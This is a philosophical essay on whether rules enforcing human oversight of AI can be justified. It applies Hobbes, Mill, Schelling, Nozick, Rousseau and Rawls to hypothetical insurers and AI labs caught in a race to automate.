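Hobbes imagines people living with no power over them, a condition later writers call the state of nature. He begins chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, with their rough equality. The weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining forces with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. People of similar ability also have similar hopes, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies.

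Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people fight for gain, distrust (which he calls "diffidence") for safety, and glory for reputation. Someone who plants a field can expect others to try to take it, and his best protection is to overpower anyone who might threaten him before they can act. A few people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Everyone else would gladly live within modest bounds, but they would not last long if they only defended themselves, so they have to expand too.

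All three motives can drive a race to automate. Birch may drop its reviewers to win customers, because it expects Alder to drop its own, or because its chief executive wants to run the first fully automated insurer. If Birch is acting only out of fear of Alder, proof that Alder is keeping its reviewers may be enough to stop it, but even a large fine may not stop a chief executive who wants fame.

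The philosopher Gregory Kavka doubted that striking first is always sensible. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009) reports his objection that an attacker marks himself as especially dangerous and gives everyone else a reason to deal with him first. Similarly, the first insurer to dismiss its reviewers may attract the first lawsuits. This risk weakens the pressure to strike first but does not make anyone safe. Hobbes uses "war" to mean any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, even if no one is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

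The assumption of equality fits AI companies less well. A company far ahead of its rivals has less to fear from them and may see little reason to accept a rule. Hobbes thought that people who consider themselves equals will make peace only on equal terms, and so that nobody should claim a right he would deny to the rest. A rule that exempted the leading company would violate this principle.

### The danger of going first

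Hobbes thinks reason can show people a way out. His first "law of nature" requires them to seek peace while there is hope of it, and otherwise to defend themselves by every means they have. His second, in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, requires each person to give up his right to do as he likes, provided that others are willing to do so too. Anyone who gave it up alone would make himself prey, which Hobbes thinks nobody has a duty to do. In his view, we must always want peace but need not act on that desire until it is safe. Alder's directors would do all that Hobbes asks by sincerely offering to keep their reviewers if Birch kept its own.

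The problem arises when one party has to perform first. Hobbes calls a contract a "covenant" when at least one party performs later and the other has to trust him in the meantime. Suppose both insurers have dismissed their reviewers, and Alder agrees to rehire in January if Birch will do so in June. By June, Alder has paid for five months of reviews while Birch undercut it, and Birch may prefer not to rehire. Hobbes says that whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger.

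Hobbes says that without a power over both parties, any reasonable suspicion makes such a covenant void, provided the suspicion rests on something that happened after the agreement. If Alder knew when it signed that Birch was ambitious, it cannot withdraw for that reason, but it could withdraw if it found out that Birch had since cancelled its plans to rehire.

A pledge by one company is weaker still. Hobbes held that a promise to give something in future does not bind the person who makes it if they receive nothing in return and give no other sign of commitment. Anthropic's former pledge to pause was closer to this kind of promise than to a covenant, since it did not depend on a rival promising the same. Hobbes thought people could be held to their word only by fear of the consequences of breaking it or by pride in not needing to break it. He considered such pride too rare to rely on, especially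 among people who pursue wealth or power.

In chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His solution is the most sweeping form of mutual coercion. Each person agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the other does the same. Whoever receives these rights becomes the sovereign and can use everyone's combined strength to make them keep the peace.

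### One penalty with two jobs

Hobbes requires a punishment that applies to everyone equally and is greater than the benefit a person expects from breaking his covenant. The punishment deters people who would otherwise cheat and assures those willing to cooperate that others will not exploit them. Hobbes says that once a government can compel both sides, the person who must perform first can no longer reasonably fear that the other will break the agreement, so he has to keep his word. Pomona College's lecture notes *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) describe how mutual fear then subsides. If you are not worried that I will attack, you have less reason to attack me, and if you think I am not worried about you, you have even less reason.

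Deterrence and assurance can require very different amounts of force. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. In the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 1 by dropping the checks, whatever the other company does, so the expected penalty must exceed 1 to deter it. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 4, however much the companies trust each other.

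In the insurers' assurance game, Alder gains 3 − 4*p* by dropping its checks, where *p* is the chance that Birch keeps its own, so the expected penalty has to be more than that. If Alder thinks Birch is 70 per cent likely to keep its checks, an expected penalty of just over 0.2 is enough, a fifth of what the prisoner's dilemma requires. If an inspector's report raises Alder's estimate to 80 per cent, no penalty is needed.

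This advantage depends on the companies already trusting each other to some degree. When *p* is 50 per cent, the assurance game requires the same penalty as the prisoner's dilemma, and when *p* is 25 per cent, it requires a penalty twice as large. If the companies deeply distrust one another, a government might therefore do better to start with inspections, which can raise *p*, than with heavier fines.

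In practice, a company may not know whether its rival is greedy or only nervous. Suppose Alder has the payoffs of the assurance game but thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Birch has those of the prisoner's dilemma. A greedy Birch would certainly drop its checks, so Alder can be at most 70 per cent confident that Birch will keep them. Alder needs to be at least 75 per cent confident to keep its own checks, so it drops them. A willing Birch with the same doubts about Alder does the same, and both companies lose the reviewers they wanted to keep.

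An expected penalty of 2 prevents this. A greedy company now keeps its checks, because the penalty exceeds the 1 it would gain by dropping them. Alder can therefore be at least 30 per cent confident in Birch, and the penalty also reduces the confidence Alder needs to 25 per cent. Greedy and willing companies both keep their checks, so none is penalised. Hobbes's modest people are in Alder's position. They arm themselves only because a few of their neighbours might be conquerors.

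Scholars disagree about which game describes Hobbes's state of nature. Moehler lists John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier among those who read it as a prisoner's dilemma played once, and Kavka and Jean Hampton among those who read it as one played repeatedly. Moehler argues that it is an assurance game, in which cooperating is worth 4 if the other person cooperates and −2 if he doesn't, while defecting is worth 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if he doesn't. With these payoffs, a person should cooperate if the probability that the other will cooperate is more than two-thirds. If Moehler is right, most people in the state of nature need assurance that others will cooperate, and the sovereign needs deterrence mainly for the exceptions.

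### The Foole

Hobbes gives the case for cheating to a character he calls the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no justice and asks why he should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) points out that Hobbes is paraphrasing a psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole is thinking especially of a prize so large, such as a kingdom, that whoever wins it can ignore other people's disapproval and power.

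The reply, in chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, covers only cases in which the other party has already performed or a government can compel performance. Hobbes first argues that a lucky result does not make a reckless choice reasonable. He then argues that nobody can survive the state of nature without allies, and that a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a group only if its members misjudge him. He would be foolish to stake his life on that. A rebel who tries to seize a kingdom cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

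Hobbes's claim that breaking a promise never benefits the person who breaks it is hard to believe, since some breaches stay secret. The University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433*, another set of lecture notes, describes two readings that make the claim more plausible. He may mean that a breach sometimes turns out well but is never the best choice given the evidence available beforehand. Or he may mean, as Kavka proposed, that when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, people do better by following a general rule of keeping covenants than by judging each case themselves.

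A government can also reduce the expected gain from cheating. In an example of Moehler's, the Foole gets 6 if he cheats undetected and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills him. If he thinks the chance of detection is three in eight, he can expect only 3 from cheating, less than the 4 he gets by cooperating with people who cooperate. With these figures, any chance of detection above one in four would make cheating worse than cooperating. Moehler agrees with Hobbes that the sovereign must always punish the Foole, if necessary by expelling or killing him.

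A larger prize makes cheating harder to deter. If cheating undetected were worth 60 instead of 6, the chance of detection would have to be above 90 per cent. A company that expects advanced AI to give it an unbeatable lead is in much the same position as the Foole with his kingdom. Hobbes's point about allies may not apply to such a company, because it might hope that its AI systems would do the work it now needs suppliers, staff and partners to do. Later punishment would not deter it either if it expected to be too powerful to punish. To stop it, an enforcer would have to discover the breach before the company gained its lead. Hobbes could still reply that nobody can reasonably count on such a lead, and his reply would be stronger if the winner might also lose control of its AI.

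Hobbes's reply to the Foole may also imply that promises don't need a common power. Pomona College's *The laws of nature* explains that if it is rational to perform second, the first party knows that the second will not cheat, and can safely go first. People could then agree not to attack one another and keep the agreement without a state. Hampton argues that they don't because they are too short-sighted to see the long-term benefits of cooperation. Moehler answers that far-sighted people would also fail to cooperate if they lacked assurance that others would.

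Both explanations allow that promises can sometimes hold without an enforcer. A few companies that need one another's goodwill, can see what the others do and expect to deal with one another for years might well keep their word. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that unenforced promises always fail. They are most likely to fail when companies can hide a breach, or when one successful breach would be worth more than a good reputation.

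### Trusting the promise that creates the enforcer

Hobbes has people escape a world without trust by making a promise, which is odd. If covenants without the sword are only words, then the covenant that is supposed to create the sword is only words too. According to Pomona College, the social contract also does not explain how the sovereign gets the physical power to punish anyone.

Hampton answers that people founding a state don't have to rely on promises, because they only have to settle on the same ruler. David Hume gave the similar example of two people rowing a boat, who fall into the same stroke without promising anything. Suppose Alder and Birch both want an inspector but prefer different ones. Each values its own favourite at 3, the other company's favourite at 2 and having no common inspector at 0. Once Alder has settled on one of the two, Birch does best to accept the same one,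 even if it preferred the other. Hampton suggested that a series of elections could lead people to a single choice. Kavka also treated the founding of the state as a coordination problem, which he solved in two stages, although Moehler considers Kavka's argument some distance from Hobbes's text.

In his later work, Gauthier gave a different answer. He argued that a person disposed to keep agreements with others like himself gains by it, because they will let him into profitable arrangements that known cheats miss. Some promises could then hold without force, so long as people can tell who is trustworthy, which is hard for companies that guard their plans from one another.

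Coordination explains how people might choose an enforcer, but an inspector whom both insurers accept still has no way to collect a fine. Companies in a single country can avoid this problem because their government can use its existing courts and police to enforce a new rule. States have no government above them, so they would have to enforce any agreement between them themselves.

### Promises made from fear

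Hobbes held that a promise made from fear can still bind. A prisoner of war who promises a ransom in exchange for his life must pay it if his captor trusts him to. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one must keep it unless he has some new cause for fear. In chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes extends the point to government. People choose a sovereign because they fear one another, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear made promises void, he argues, nobody would have a duty to obey any government.

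A company such as Alder might likewise sign a rule on oversight because it fears that its rival Birch will undercut it, or because a minister has threatened to cancel its public contracts. Hobbes would hold it to its word in both cases. But if Alder signs for fear of Birch, the rule puts the same burden on Birch and removes the danger Alder feared, whereas if it signs for fear of the minister, the minister gets what he wanted by making the threat.

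Commentators have had similar doubts about Hobbes's conqueror. A covenant requires both sides to give something up, and Martinich, in *Introduction to Hobbes's Political Philosophy*, finds it hard to see what right the victor gives up when the defeated agree to let him use them as he pleases. Gauthier called this agreement a "degenerate covenant". Hobbes also allowed the law to release people from some forced promises. Someone who promises money to a thief is bound to pay only until the civil law discharges him, so a court could in principle release a company from a pledge that an official had extorted.

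Even if a promise made under political pressure is binding, it is poor evidence for the first premise, that the racers would do better under the rule by their own standards. A company may sign just to keep its government contracts, while still thinking that the race is better for it than the rule.

### How much power the enforcer needs

Hobbes concluded that the sovereign's power must be unlimited and undivided. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, he gives the sovereign command of the army, the power to tax, the final say in every dispute and the right to decide which books people may publish. The subjects make their covenant with one another, not with the sovereign, so he cannot break it and they can never claim that he has forfeited his position. Hobbes thought the sovereign's powers were useless apart, because a judge needs someone to carry out his sentences and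 an army needs money. He blamed the English civil war on the belief that power was divided among King, Lords and Commons.

A rule on human oversight of AI needs a much less powerful enforcer than Hobbes's sovereign. The enforcer must be able to inspect companies, settle disputes about their conduct, impose penalties large enough to matter and pay its own staff. Hobbes was right that such powers depend on one another, since an inspector is of little use without the power to punish, as is a judge who cannot find out the facts. But none of these powers depends on commanding an army or censoring books. Hobbes himself accepted that the sovereign could hand over some powers, such as the right to coin money, and still protect his subjects.

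Hobbes's other argument for unlimited power is that anyone able to limit the sovereign must be more powerful still, and would then be the real sovereign. Even if this holds for a whole state, courts and a legislature can still limit a regulator, because they already have authority over it. Hobbes also thought that the evils of any government are slight compared with those of civil war. John Locke later replied that an unlimited ruler could be worse than the disorder.

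The argument does support having an enforcer that every party can rely on, and Hobbes's conditions for peace suggest what that requires. He would let nobody judge his own case, or any case in which he stood to gain from one side's victory. That would rule out a panel run by the leading companies, or an inspector who owned shares in one of them. He also thought a small alliance gives little security, because a modest gain in strength on the other side can decide the outcome. He wanted an alliance large enough that its enemies had no advantage clear enough to tempt them to attack. If five of seven companies kept a rule and the other two could take the market from them, the five would still have reason to race. Hobbes also thought people must unite for longer than a single battle or war, since they fall out again once the common enemy is gone. A rule on oversight that lapsed after a year or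 two could leave the companies where they started.

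## How a rule that binds everyone can leave each freer

An enforcer can make every company keep a rule, and the argument's third premise is that such a rule would also free each company to do what it prefers. This sounds contradictory, because a penalty works by making one of a company's choices worse. Whether it really is depends on what coercion is and on what each company wanted before there was a rule.

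### What counts as coercion

Most recent philosophical work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, who later became a leading defender of libertarianism. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one party coerces another if and only if all of the following are true:

- the coercer aims to keep the target from doing something;
- the coercer communicates a claim to the target;
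- the claim is that, if the target does the thing, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it;
- the target finds the claim credible;
- the target does not do the thing;
- part of the target's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

A robber who demands your money or your life meets all six conditions when you hand over your wallet. But a salesman's offer can take the same form, because he will withhold the holiday unless you pay. Nozick therefore distinguished the two by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat makes its target worse off than this baseline, and an offer does not. The normal course can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him in return for some task. This is an offer compared with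 what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the target would prefer, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer proposed a two-part test for coercion. The coercer must threaten to leave the target worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights, and the target must have no reasonable choice but to give in.

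Competitive pressure fits both accounts badly. When Birch dismisses its reviewers and cuts its premiums, it demands nothing of Alder and makes no claim that Alder could believe or give in to. It would have done the same whatever Alder did. Alder may have no reasonable choice but to follow, which meets half of Wertheimer's test, but not the other half, because Birch has every right to lower its prices and Alder has no right to keep its customers. Alder has still lost the option of keeping both its reviewers and its customers.

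Some writers would call this coercion anyway. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) describes a similar dispute about wages. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson held that workers without capital are coerced because they have no choice about selling their labour. Nozick replied that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily, provided everyone else acted within their rights. Zimmerman objects that this makes coercion depend on a prior question about rights. Socialists and defenders of the market both believed they were arguing about freedom, but on Nozick's definition they would first have to settle who was entitled to what. Once they had settled that, they would no longer need to know whether anyone was coerced.

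Zimmerman also points out that a robbery victim who hands over his money is doing what he most wants to do in the circumstances, but his freedom suffers because he never wanted to face that choice. The same is true of Alder, but Zimmerman also asks whether someone put the victim in that position. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to destitute people on an island. The offer is coercive if the employer has stopped them from building boats to leave. Birch would be doing something similar if it paid hospitals to refuse to deal with insurers that employed reviewers, but not if it merely charged less.

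It therefore seems clearer to say that competition can limit a company's freedom without coercing it. This removes one familiar defence of using the law to help. Immanuel Kant thought coercion could be justified when it stops someone from hindering another's freedom, but he meant hindrances that violate people's rights, and Birch has not violated any of Alder's.

A law backed by a fine meets Nozick's conditions for coercion when a company obeys it partly to avoid the fine. On Wertheimer's test, a fair fine might not be coercive, because it would leave an offender no worse off than it ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moral definitions like Wertheimer's make it hard to understand how coercion could be justified. Hardin defends coercion, so Nozick's account is more useful here.

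### Mill's nine-hour day

John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), explained how people might need a law to get what they already want. He was generally suspicious of compulsion and held that the burden of proof always lies with those who defend a prohibition. He thought usefulness alone almost never justifies one unless people of ordinary good intentions can come to believe that they should not want to do what it forbids. But he made an exception for cases in which people judge their own interest correctly and can secure it only by acting together. The law then serves "to give effect to that judgment", not to overrule it.

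Mill asks the reader to suppose that factory workers would benefit from a nine-hour day instead of a ten-hour one, because they would earn as much or nearly as much. A worker who refused the tenth hour on his own would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages. If everyone else worked nine hours for the old day's pay, a worker who stayed for the tenth would earn that pay and an hour's wages besides. Suppose the old wage is one shilling an hour and a worker values the free hour at *v* shillings:

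| | The others work ten hours | The others work nine hours |
|---|---|---|
| **He works ten hours** | 10 | 11 |
| **He works nine hours** | 9 + *v* | 10 + *v* |

Working the tenth hour is better by 1 − *v* in both columns, so a worker who values his free hour at less than a shilling will work ten hours whatever the others do. But anyone who values the hour at all would be better off if everyone worked nine, since 10 + *v* is more than 10. Workers with *v* between 0 and 1 therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

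Mill thought an agreement among the workers would fail unless they enforced it through public opinion almost as strictly as a law. He would have preferred a custom of working nine hours, with anyone free to work longer. But he expected so many people to choose the longer day that the rest would have to follow. Everyone would then again work ten hours at the old pay, including those who had worked longer to earn more.

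Mill attached several conditions to the argument. The shorter day must really benefit the workers, so wages must hold up and the trade must keep its markets. He called this a question of fact in each case. The workers must generally be convinced of the benefit, and each must be better off working nine hours if the others do too. Even then, he did not recommend such a law for the England of his time, where he said nobody had asked for one.

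The condition about wages matters most. If a day's pay stays at 10 shillings, the law benefits even the worker who would break it to earn 11. If pay falls to 9.5 shillings, the law benefits only those who value the free hour at more than half a shilling. A parent struggling to feed a family might value it at less, and would be worse off under the law. The condition about markets matters for AI too, because a rule on oversight in one country might drive customers to companies abroad.

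Mill's other example shows how easily this kind of argument can leave people out. Edward Gibbon Wakefield wanted colonial governments to charge a high price for unoccupied land, so that new settlers would spend some years working for wages before they could buy any. Mill argued that everyone would gain from the resulting supply of labour, but that no settler would gain by being the only one to delay buying land. But the labourers would have to put off owning land first and trust that the benefits would reach them later. Mill's argument also leaves out the peoples who already lived on much of this land.

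### Hockey helmets and relative position

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, found the same problem in sport. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, *Newsweek* quoted a player who admitted it was foolish not to wear a helmet. He didn't wear one because the other players didn't, but he thought everyone would wear one without complaint if the league required it. Another player, Don Awrey, vowed to wear a helmet whatever people said, but Schelling notes that anyone who watched the games on Boston television knew he did not.

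According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players skate without helmets when given the choice but almost always support a helmet rule in secret ballots. The secrecy may matter, since some players feared ridicule for wearing a helmet and might also fear it for voting openly for the rule.

Schelling analyses situations in which each person chooses between two actions, and each person's result depends on how many others make the same choice. He uses *k* for the smallest number of people who would benefit from holding back together even if everyone else carried on. One refusal ruins the agreement if *k* is the whole group, but if *k* is smaller, any group of at least *k* people can benefit from holding back without the rest, though they may resent the free riders.

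A rule that binds everyone can keep a precaution from reflecting badly on those who take it, largely regardless of the size of the penalty. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, an insurer may worry that if it alone employs physicians to check its AI, investors will think its software is poor. If every insurer has to employ them, investors can't draw that conclusion.

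Robert Frank, another American economist, has argued that traps like this are common because many rewards depend on a person's position relative to others. In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), he gives the example of bull elk, whose large antlers help them defeat other bulls but make it harder to escape from wolves. If every bull's antlers were half the size, the same bulls would win their fights and all the bulls would be safer. Likewise, a hockey player who removes his helmet gains an advantage only while his opponents keep theirs on. Once every player has removed his helmet, they are all in more danger and none has gained an advantage.

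Frank's account only partly fits insurers' race to automate. An insurer's advantage from being the cheapest lasts only until its rivals catch up, but patients still benefit from lower premiums and quicker decisions after every insurer has automated. Under a rule requiring human review, patients would lose some of those benefits. The account is a better fit for companies competing to build the most capable AI, to the extent that they value being ahead of one another more than the capabilities themselves.

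Schelling's simplest cases assume that everyone has the same payoffs, as in Mill's example at full pay. When payoffs differ, a rule can harm some of those it binds. In one of Schelling's diagrams, up to 80 per cent of the group can benefit from holding back together. The total benefit is greatest when everyone holds back, but the remaining 20 per cent lose by doing so unless the others share their gains with them. Schelling adds that people who need help to act together may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly, in which case escaping the dilemma is "their problem, not necessarily ours".

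### Binding oneself and binding others

People sometimes restrict their own choices without asking anyone else to do the same. Schelling (1980) gives the example of "Christmas saving", which banks offer to people who find it hard to put money aside. The saver is guarding only against his own future weakness. An AI company that promises to keep human reviewers whatever its rivals do binds itself in much the same way.

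Mill was cautious even about this. He thought that people are poor judges of what will suit them in the distant future, and that the law should be slow to enforce permanent commitments and should let people out of them if they make a good case to an impartial authority. A rule on AI oversight has to cover systems that do not exist yet, so it should probably include a similar way to revise it. This need not conflict with Hobbes's view that agreements should last, since an impartial body could amend the rule without letting it lapse.

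Each of Mill's factory workers is willing to accept a limit on his own hours if the others accept it too. A contract can achieve this if it takes effect only once enough people have signed and lets a court fine anyone who then breaks it. The fine applies only to people who agreed to it.

A law usually also binds people who never agreed to it. Even if it began as a bargain among the willing, its supporters cannot justify it to someone who refused merely by pointing out that they accept the same limits. When a hockey league adopts a helmet rule, the players who wanted it get what they asked for, but a player who voted against it has to wear a helmet because other people wanted him to.

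### Three insurers and one rule

Suppose a third insurer, Cedar, competes with Alder and Birch, and none of them employs reviewers. The legislature then requires a physician to review every AI decision to refuse a treatment costing more than $10,000. The three companies want different things:

- Alder would like to have reviewers but would lose too many customers if it were the only one to pay for them.
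- Birch does not care, because reviewers would save it as much in lawsuits as they cost in wages.
- Cedar has built its business on instant decisions and wants no reviewers at all.

Their payoffs might look like this:

| | Nobody reviews | It reviews alone | All review under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder** | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Birch** | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| **Cedar** | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The rule leaves Alder freer because, although it can no longer operate without reviewers, it can now have reviewers and keep its customers, which it wanted all along. If Alder is happy to comply once its rivals do, Nozick's last condition is not met and the rule does not coerce it. If Alder would still cheat, the fine does coerce it, but it ends up with 3 instead of 1.

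The rule only burdens Birch, which has to keep records and admit inspectors, at a cost of 0.1, and can no longer change its mind about reviewers. Birch may hire them because of the fine. But Zimmerman holds that coercion must leave a person considerably worse off, and Birch has lost very little.

Cedar falls from 3 to 1 and complies only because of the fine. Its case meets all of Nozick's conditions for coercion, so the rule coerces it. If the third premise means that the rule frees every company to do what it prefers, it is false for this industry, because the rule frees only the companies that want oversight but cannot sustain it alone.

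Whether Alder could be freed without coercing Cedar depends on Schelling's *k*. If Alder would lose its customers mainly to Birch, *k* is two, and Alder could pay Birch a little more than 0.1 to sign an enforceable contract that leaves Cedar out. If Cedar could take Alder's customers by itself, *k* is three, and a contract without Cedar would not help. Alder could try to buy Cedar's agreement, but the rule is worth only 2 to Alder, and the others would need at least 2.1 in total to cover their losses.

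A libertarian can object that the rule benefits only Alder. Alder's rivals were acting within their rights, so by Nozick's standard Alder gave up its reviewers voluntarily. The state has forced Cedar to change its business and made Birch pay for inspections so that Alder can have the market it prefers. The libertarian may add that if Alder cannot afford to compensate them, the rule is not worth what it costs the companies. The state could instead intervene in the gentler way Mill described, by giving information and advice without issuing commands. For example, it could publish how often each insurer wrongly refuses treatment and let customers decide.

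Mill answered a similar objection by arguing that it would also count against laws against theft. We need those laws because everyone benefits if nobody steals, but no one has an interest in being the only person who refrains. The libertarian can reply that laws against theft protect people's rights, whereas Alder has no right to be protected from cheaper competitors. This is a good reply to someone who defends the rule only as a way of freeing Alder. It is weaker if Cedar's unreviewed refusals cheat patients of treatment they have paid for, because Cedar has no right to do that, but then the reason for coercing Cedar is to protect its patients rather than to free Alder.

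### Forced to be free

Jean-Jacques Rousseau offered a way to deny that such a law makes Cedar less free. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguished a person's private will from the general will, which each person shares as a citizen and which aims at the common good. Rousseau wrote that the whole community should compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which only means that he will be "forced to be free". A follower of Rousseau could argue that Cedar's directors, as citizens, already want fair rules for everyone, and that the fine makes them act on that wish instead of Cedar's business interest.

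Rousseau's phrase describes Alder better than Cedar. If Alder wants the rule but would be tempted to break it, the fine holds it to its own choice. Cedar has made no such choice. If officials may assume that Cedar's true will differs from everything its directors say, they can treat any refusal as consent. Rousseau distinguished the general will from what most people wanted, but he relied on votes to discover it and held that an outvoted citizen had been mistaken about it. Mill warned that when people speak of a nation's power over itself, they usually mean the majority's power over everyone else. He thought that popular governments were as ready as any oligarchy to abuse that power if they expected public support.

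Rousseau also argued, more modestly and more plausibly, that laws applying to everyone protect each citizen from depending on the private power of others. The rule protects Alder in this way, because Alder no longer has to copy its most ruthless competitor. It might one day protect Cedar too, if a stronger company entered the market and undercut it. But Cedar is doing well without that protection, and its directors may prefer to take the risk. Anyone who wants to bind Cedar therefore needs a reason other than Cedar's own freedom, such as the harm to its patients or a duty of fairness to the other insurers.

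## Who has to agree, and what may be done to those who refuse

Cedar's directors do not want the rule on human review and never agreed to it. The argument's fourth premise is that those affected by a rule agree to it, or that others may hold them to it anyway. Hardin's formula does not distinguish these two possibilities, because under it coercion counts as mutually agreed upon even when 51 people force 49 others to keep a rule they reject. Hardin acknowledged that people need not enjoy the coercion they agree to, since everyone grumbles about taxes. But taxpayers who grumble and still vote for the tax have agreed to it, unlike those who vote against it.

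A company might refuse a rule that would benefit it. Suppose five companies are developing the most capable AI, and four of them want a pacing rule, which would make all five slow the development of capabilities until safety work catches up. The fifth, Hazel, never asked for one. The chance of a disaster that ruins all five is 20 per cent if they all race, 8 per cent if only Hazel races, and 5 per cent if they all hold back. Without a disaster, Hazel's business will be worth 100, or 120 if it takes some of the others' customers by racing while they hold back.

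| | What Hazel can expect |
|---|---|
| All five race | 80 |
| All five hold back | 95 |
| Only Hazel races | 110.4 |

Hazel would do better under the rule than in the race, but it would do best if the other four followed the rule and Hazel did not.

### Unanimity and majority

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell thought it unjust to make people pay for public spending that doesn't benefit them. In an 1896 essay on just taxation, he proposed that a legislature vote on each item of spending together with a tax to pay for it, and try different ways of dividing the cost until nearly everyone agreed. If the spending is worth more than it costs, some division leaves everyone better off. A project that cannot win near-unanimous support under any division therefore probably costs more than it is worth.

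If the pacing rule required unanimity, it would take effect only when all five companies had signed. Hazel could not refuse and still count on the others' restraint, so it would have to choose between 80 without the rule and 95 with it. It should sign, but it might ask for payment first. If the other four companies' prospects are like Hazel's, the rule is worth 15 to each of them, so Hazel could demand almost 60 for its signature. Any of the others could try the same thing, and they might still be bargaining when the disaster came. Wicksell settled for a very large majority instead of unanimity so that a few people could not block everything.

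The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this compromise into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The more votes a proposal needs, the smaller the risk that others will impose a harmful decision on you, but the more time and bargaining it takes to decide anything. Buchanan and Tullock argued that people should choose the voting rule that minimizes the combined burden of harmful decisions and the time and effort spent reaching agreement. The required share of votes need not be a simple majority. It should be higher when a decision could ruin its opponents and lower when delay is dangerous.

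A pacing rule could ruin a company, but delay in adopting one could be dangerous, so the theory does not clearly favour a high or a low voting threshold. It does give a reason to distrust a simple majority vote among the companies, because four that had fallen behind could vote to hold back the one in front, whether or not they cared about safety.

A majority of the public can also choose wrongly, because every vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose. Suppose doing without human review saves each of a million policyholders $20 a year, but 2,000 of them wrongly lose treatment worth $50,000 each. Together, the policyholders save $20 million and lose $100 million. If they already know who will lose treatment, the other 998,000 have a selfish reason to vote against review. If nobody knows, each faces a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $50,000, an average loss of $100 against a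 saving of $20, so all of them have reason to vote for review.

Buchanan and Tullock hoped that people could agree unanimously on general rules if they chose the rules before anyone knew which side of later disputes he would be on. AI companies know roughly who is ahead now, but not who will be ahead in five years. They might therefore agree to a rule that takes effect some years after its adoption, even if they would reject the same rule if it took effect immediately.

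### Agreement that nobody gave

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would give under stated conditions, whether or not they have actually given it. Rawls made it central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs. Someone who did not know which of the five companies they would own might well choose the pacing rule. On this view, Hazel refuses because it hopes to gain from the others' restraint, and its refusal is no reason to excuse it from the rule.

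In a 1973 essay on Rawls, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting without knowing its value. If you had offered him $100 for it on Monday, he would have accepted, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted on Monday does not entitle you to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Hazel's owners could make the same objection. They might have accepted a pacing rule in 2020, when they did not know whether their company would succeed, but they did not accept one, and they have since built something valuable.

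Dworkin thought that Rawls's exercise could help to show that a principle is fair, but that the reason for enforcing it would then be its fairness, not the imaginary agreement. Defenders of a pacing rule can accept this and still use the imaginary choice to check whether the rule treats the five companies fairly, so long as they do not tell Hazel that it has consented.

The result also depends on what the imaginary owner knows. Suppose Hazel is in last place and expects the rule to keep it there, making its business worth only 70 even without a disaster. It could then expect 66.5 from the rule and 80 from the race. An owner who knew he would own Hazel would refuse, but one who thought he might own any of the five could still accept. Someone has to decide which of these owners to ask, and Hazel has not agreed to that decision either.

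### Fair play

A company might owe its rivals something even without an agreement, real or imaginary. Under the principle of fair play, those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited from their restraint. Rawls added in 1964 that the scheme must be just, and that its benefits must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation.

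Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, applies the idea to AI. A company that carried on while others paused would free ride on the safer technology that the pause made possible, like a passenger who uses a city's subway without paying. Juvshik explains that philosophers tend to think this is wrong because the free rider fails to reciprocate what others have contributed. But the passenger chose to board the train, whereas Hazel cannot avoid the benefit of a safer industry, and the four companies that slowed down did not ask Hazel whether it wanted that benefit.

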